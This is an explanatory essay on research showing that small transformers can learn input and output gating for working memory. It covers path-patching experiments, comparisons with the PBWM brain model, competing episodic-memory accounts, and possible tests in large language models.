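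Surprisingly, the ignore-separated networks did worse on familiar pairings than on new ones. Soni and colleagues suggest that these networks relied heavily on memorization, and that mixing in new pairings disrupted the networks' method even for familiar pairings. They leave further study of the reversal to future work.

A bias towards answering "different" might contribute to the difference in accuracy between the groups of pairings. That answer was almost always right for ignored symbols during training, and a network that overused it would score higher on whichever group had more "different" answers. Separate accuracy figures for each answer would show whether this happened.

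All of these tests used symbols that the networks had already seen in some pairing. Soni and colleagues suggest testing entirely new symbols.

### A third register

The remaining experiment tests the theory that working memory is limited by the difficulty of managing it. The theory draws on Soni and Frank's *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025), first circulated in 2024, which tested PBWM networks on a task often used to study visual memory. The network receives two to four coloured bars, one after another, each with a different orientation. It then receives one of the orientations and has to output the colour that went with it. Colours vary continuously, and closer answers earn more reward.

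Some of the networks could chunk, using an extra layer that blended a new colour with a similar one already in memory and one stripe that could store the blend. Two shades of green might then share a stripe, leaving another free for red. The network loses some precision on the greens but is more likely to recall the red accurately.

Even when networks had enough stripes to hold every bar separately, with four of each, those that could chunk guessed less and gave more precise answers than those that could not. Soni and Frank then compared two-stripe networks that could chunk with eight-stripe networks that could not. During recall, the eight-stripe networks read from an average of 2.53 stripes at once, which mixed other colours into the answer, while the two-stripe networks read from an average of 1.08.

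When they produced an answer, the two-stripe chunking networks, with their smaller memory, were exactly right more often than the eight-stripe ones, though they also guessed slightly more. They gave no answer on about 24 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for the eight-stripe chunking networks.

Soni and Frank explain these results by credit assignment. A reward reinforces all the gating decisions that came before it, including any that did not help, and extra stripes add more decisions. A wrong answer can likewise punish a sensible decision to store something. When there were more bars than stripes, networks that could not chunk sometimes learned to leave stripes empty, which the researchers compare to giving up. Chunking networks used the same stripe repeatedly, so they had more chances to learn how to use it well.

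A transformer has no trouble storing an extra register, but Soni and colleagues found that final accuracy dropped to 95.4 percent when they trained transformers on three registers. Doubling the training time made little difference. As a rough comparison, the 20 networks trained on two registers averaged about 98.3 percent, if the published mean of 97.72 percent covers only the 15 that fell short of perfect accuracy. Adding a register would then have raised the error rate from under 2 percent to nearly 5 percent.

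Networks first trained on two registers learned the new task much faster. They passed 95 percent accuracy within the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and ended with higher scores on the gating subtasks. Networks first trained on the split-set control benefited much less. Each result is an average over 22 random starts.

The main text gives the final accuracy of the networks that started from scratch as 95.4 percent, but a figure caption puts it below 95 percent. According to the caption, networks with two-register training also began above the level that the others eventually reached. Their starting accuracy is given only as "above 95 percent", which is not precise enough to support that claim if the others reached 95.4 percent. The discrepancy does not affect the difference in learning speed.

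Earlier training helped, which suggests that the networks that started from scratch had trouble learning the better solution. They were large enough to implement it, since all the networks had the same architecture. This supports the idea that managing several items is hard even when storage is not limited.

"Credit assignment" is only a loose description of the problem, however. PBWM learns its gating from a reward signal that does not identify which decision helped, whereas a transformer learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Both are hard to train because storage and retrieval depend on each other. In a transformer, keys that encode a register and queries that search for it are useless without each other. A network that has already trained on two registers starts with both.

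The control networks also had earlier training, so extra practice alone cannot explain the advantage. But the split-set task is easier and less like the three-register task, so the control networks may have lacked more than practice in gating. For example, they had no practice in judging the same symbol under different registers.

A task where the learned gates are unhelpful would be a useful further test. Frank and Badre found that a learned rule can interfere with people's performance on a later task. Among the ten participants who did the version with the colour rule first, those who relied most on such a rule did worse on a later version that had none (r = −0.74). If transformers continue to use the gates they learned from training on two registers, they should be similarly slowed down on a task where the register label is misleading.

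Scores were generally lower for input gating than for output gating in this experiment. Soni and colleagues mention evidence that people find output gating harder to learn, which would suggest the opposite result. But the two subtasks may not be equally difficult. When a patch closes the input gate on the latest stored trial, the network has to use an older trial that it would normally ignore. Changing the register in the query only requires it to retrieve another register's current item, which it was often trained to do.

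## The case for using brain theory in interpretability, and the objections

In the theory, the brain has gates, but a transformer has none built in, so a comparison of the two designs alone would have found no match. Soni and colleagues argue that comparisons between AI systems and human thinking should also consider the mechanisms that training produces. In their view, architecture still matters because attention makes gates easy to learn, but the training task determines whether a network learns them.

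The study bears on an old dispute about how humanlike artificial networks can become. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science, brain scientists pointed out that such networks lacked many fine details of the brain, including the circuits that make gating possible. That objection is weaker if a network can learn gating without those circuits.

### What the theory supplied

Path patching can show whether a signal affects an answer, but researchers have to decide which signal to patch and what effect to expect. The theory of frontostriatal gating narrowed the choice. The task came from research on the theory, and its instruction and register tokens were the obvious ones to change. Because storing and reading are separate operations in the theory, the researchers also had a reason to patch keys and queries separately.

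The theory also implied conditions under which gates should be missing, which a description of one successful network could not do. Soni and colleagues state three predictions:

- Gates should appear only when the task requires role-addressable storage and retrieval.
- Networks with gates should cope better with new inputs and with harder versions of the task.
- Adding items should hurt performance even when storage is free, and earlier practice in gating should reduce the damage.

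Traylor and colleagues had already found gates in 2024, so the positive half of the first prediction, that gates would appear, was not a forecast. They had left separate symbol sets and additional registers to future work, so the tests of when gates fail to appear and of a third register were new.

Researchers have found a mechanism of this general kind without using neuroscience. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which divide the work between two layers in much the same way, by analyzing small language models. A careful machine-learning researcher might also have thought of giving each register its own symbols. The prediction about a third register is harder to reach without neuroscience, since the design of attention gives no reason to expect that three items would be much harder to manage than two.

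Relying on a theory also has a drawback, because researchers tend to look for what it describes. Frontostriatal gating concerns access to memory, but the step that the patching experiments leave unexplained comes after access, when the model compares the stored symbol with the new one.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, makes a more general case for starting from a theory. It draws on a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,510 transistors that ran early video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not another, because they performed generic operations that only one of the games used. The result alone could have suggested that they were "Donkey Kong" transistors. Seol concludes that the methods lacked a theory of which parts perform which roles, and sees the same problem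 in interpretability methods such as activation patching. This criticism applies less to the Brown study than to most, because the researchers began with specific roles and could say what each patch should do.

Seol wants to use cognitive science even earlier, to choose the architecture before training. The proposed system would combine separate modules for vision, hearing, working memory and executive gating, and use a transformer only for episodic memory. The proposal is a plan for experiments and has no results yet. The Brown study offers some evidence that a separate gating module is unnecessary, though only on one small task.

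### What Frank and Pavlick hope for

Frank hopes the work will help both AI and neuroscience. Large language models need enormous amounts of training, and brain-inspired algorithms might let them learn strategies such as gating from less data. A useful strategy found in a language model could also prompt neuroscientists to look for something similar in the brain and improve their own models. The closest evidence that brain-inspired training could reduce the data needed is that networks learned to handle three registers faster after practice on two. But the practice also takes training data, so this doesn't yet show a reduction in the total.

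Pavlick suggests that there may be something "natural" about the gating solution, since the network could have solved the task in many other ways. She asks what pressures in the learning environment might make such solutions "inevitable". The published training did not make them inevitable, since all 20 additional networks learned the task well but only three mastered both gating tests early.

Frank has also said that he and his colleagues believe ChatGPT does something similar when a user corrects it. On this view, the model uses a form of input gating to modify the wrong part of its answer, then output gating to write replies that reflect the correction. This is conjecture, as the study did not examine ChatGPT. The small network suggests a slightly different account, because it cannot modify an earlier item. A correction would remain in the context alongside the wrong answer, and later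 queries would have to favour the correction.

The two laboratories have since pursued a broader analogy. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), Russin, Pavlick and Frank studied in-context learning, in which a network works out a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. They liken this to working memory, and the usual learning by weight changes to slower, long-term learning. A network develops in-context learning only after a lot of this slower learning. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Pavlick compares this to learning board games, where the first takes a while but by the hundredth you pick up the rules quickly.

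*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025), the preprint of the study, describes an experiment in which coloured animals have positions on a grid, with the colour setting one coordinate and the animal the other. After training on 12,000 such tasks, a transformer could see nine of the 25 combinations and place the other 16. It did better when related examples were grouped together. People showed the same pattern in the original human study, where 47 of 58 participants generalized with grouped examples and 36 of 60 with shuffled ones.

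The researchers then blocked the network's attention to some of the examples at random. The network became worse at working out new tasks but remembered them better, because more errors meant larger changes to its weights. People show a similar trade-off when their working memory is under load. These experiments show that in-context learning depends on attention, but they do not identify gates. The preprint cites the gating study and suggests using similar techniques to look for gates.

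### Is "gating" only a new name for attention?

One objection is that "input gate" and "output gate" are only new labels for standard parts of attention, a possibility Soni and colleagues raise themselves. An LSTM's gates work by simple multiplication, and attention also multiplies, so every transformer has gates in a weak sense. They respond with the split-set controls, in which networks with the same attention mechanism failed one or both gating tests. They therefore use "gating" to mean something a transformer can lack, namely keys that reflect the instruction to store or ignore and queries that specify the register.

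Queries and keys act together in a single dot product, so assigning storage to one and reading to the other can seem arbitrary. Soni and colleagues reply that the brain's gates also depend on each other, since information must be stored in memory before it can be read out. They add that patching a key and patching a query have different effects.

However, part of this division comes from the architecture. A key describes the position that holds the item, while a query describes the position that needs an answer. An item's own instruction is therefore most likely to act through its key, and the probe's register to act through the query. Training determined only how the network ignores items. It made ignored items hard to find, but it could instead have let the network find them and emptied their value vectors.

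Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Some think items enter working memory only through a controlled gate, while others think paying attention to an item is enough to store it. Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, conclude that both happen. In an earlier experiment they discuss, people identified letters, each an X or an O, and remembered only those in red frames. When people had one letter to keep in mind, they responded faster to letters they had to store than to those they had to ignore. They may have stored every letter automatically by attending to it, and then had to remove the unwanted ones. When they had two letters to keep, one for each side of the screen, storing became slower than ignoring. Kessler and Verschooren explain that people then had to bind each letter to its side, and that changing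 a binding requires gating.

The result resembles the one in transformers, because either letter could appear on either side, just as any symbol can appear in either register. But the match is incomplete, since networks in the ignore-integrated control learned an input gate even though each symbol already identified its register.

### The episodic-memory alternative

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, connect keys and values to episodic memory, the memory for particular events. They propose that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. Like an entry in a book's index, a key helps locate a memory but doesn't hold its content.

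On this account, people forget mainly because they cannot find memories that are still stored. In one set of reviewed experiments, people saw a series of word lists and tried to recall the list before the latest one. Their performance depended on the length of that list but not the newer one, so the newer words had apparently not pushed out the older ones. In another study, rats learned to expect a shock in one setting, and a week later they also froze in a different setting. Briefly returning them to the first setting made their fear specific to it again, unless they had damage to the hippocampus.

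The patching results fit this account well. Closing the gate on the latest stored trial only had to make the symbol before it findable again, not restore it.

Soni and colleagues reply that working memory faces different demands from episodic memory. Episodic memory has a high capacity but is vulnerable to proactive interference, in which older items get in the way of newer ones. Working memory has to manage a few current items, and only the present content of each register matters, not its history. They also argue that the absence of gates in the control tasks points to challenges beyond ordinary key-value retrieval.

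The control tasks do not separate the two theories very well. Gershman and colleagues expect keys to become good at distinguishing the memories that a task requires the system to tell apart. In a small simulation, they trained keys and values together and found that the keys of different classes moved apart, while the values came to represent the content. Such keys would not need to encode the register if the symbol already identified it, so the episodic theory is also consistent with the control results.

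Interference is a better way to tell the theories apart, but the Brown task barely tests it. If the registers come up equally often, the last trial in a sequence has an average of only about 1.3 outdated items in its register. A simple calculation shows why more would matter. Suppose that *n* outdated items each score Δ below the current one, and ignore everything else in the context. The softmax then gives the current item a weight of

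$$a_{\text{current}} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

With Δ = 4, the current item gets 98 percent of the attention when there is one outdated item, 85 percent when there are ten and 35 percent when there are a hundred. A network could compensate by learning a larger Δ, but short training sequences create little pressure to do so. In PBWM, an overwritten item would not compete with the current one.

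Soni and colleagues suggest that attention could support several forms of memory and that the task shapes the mechanism that emerges, so they do not present the theories as rivals. Gershman and colleagues also allow for a combination, since they discuss proposals that short-term memory holds pointers to long-term memories instead of copies.

Seol, who also compares the transformer to the hippocampus, goes further and denies that plain attention has a separable gate. Attention ranks items in the same operation that retrieves them, whereas the basal ganglia can withhold or release access to a memory and adjust this according to reward. Seol adds that a longer context accumulates information without selectively maintaining it. The patching experiments partly answer this objection, because changing a key alone can withhold an item. They do not show an independent control circuit, and the Brown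 researchers do not claim to have found one.

### How far the likeness goes

| | PBWM | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored item | never enters the stripe | stays in the context, but queries pass over it |
| Replaced item | disappears from the stripe | stays in the context and can still compete |
| Moment of replacement | when the new item is stored | when the network reads |
| Learning | dopamine-like signals based on reward | backpropagation of errors |

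In the transformer, a later symbol cannot change the key of an earlier one, so the network has to favour the newer item each time it reads. The input gate replaces items in PBWM, but the transformer does much of this work at the reading stage. The terms "input gating" and "output gating" therefore cover different parts of the work in the two systems.

Learning differs just as much. Gershman and colleagues note that the brain would need a biologically plausible approximation of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate weight changes for gradient descent, to learn keys and queries as the transformer did. They also describe a proposed alternative in which local signals combine with a global one, possibly dopamine, to store keys. A key-value memory may therefore not need backpropagation, although the Brown network was trained with it.

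The transformer also had far more practice than the human participants. It trained on 60 million answers, while the students in Kessler and Verschooren's first experiment began with 40 practice trials on a one-item version of the task. But the students had instructions and a lifetime of other learning to draw on.

Traylor and colleagues concede much of this at the outset, calling transformers "obviously bad models of human sequence processing". They treat whether transformers can learn gating as a separate question. The differences even help the claim that similar demands can produce similar functions in different machinery. But they also suggest that transformer components could improve models of the brain. That would require more than similar function, because a modeller would need to explain how cells could do what attention does. Gershman and colleagues review one proposal in which part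 of this is done by astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that can influence the connections between neurons.

### From tiny networks to large language models

The Brown networks had four attention heads and learned one task. Soni and colleagues call their findings a proof of concept and leave other working memory tests to future work. One such test is the n-back task, in which people judge whether an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. They expect the same principles to hold, but suspect that training on many tasks would produce the most robust gates. A large language model has many more layers, as well as perceptrons, so it has more ways to keep track of current information.

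One reason for caution is that similar transformers succeeded on a related task but struggled to generalize beyond the kind of data they had trained on. Traylor and colleagues compare their own task to this one, the flip-flop task that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, which has one register, two symbols and long sequences. The 2026 tests with new pairings of symbols and registers address one form of generalization, but Soni and colleagues leave the effect of sequence length to future work. Longer sequences would contain more outdated items and would require position vectors that the network had never used in training.

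The group's evidence on large language models comes from Russin and colleagues, who gave the coloured-animal task to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old models. Each model saw nine examples in its prompt and generalized well to new combinations, especially when related examples were grouped together. Both did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that colour and animal no longer each set one coordinate. These similarities in behaviour provide little evidence about gating, because no animal's position changes during the task, so a model never has to replace an old value with a new one.

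A closer test would be to give a large language model a text in which several names repeatedly change value, then ask for the current value of one of them. Researchers could patch only the keys at that name's latest value, or only the query at the question. If the gating account holds at that scale, patching the keys to make the latest value unavailable should make the model return the previous one, and patching the query to specify another name should make it return that name's current value.
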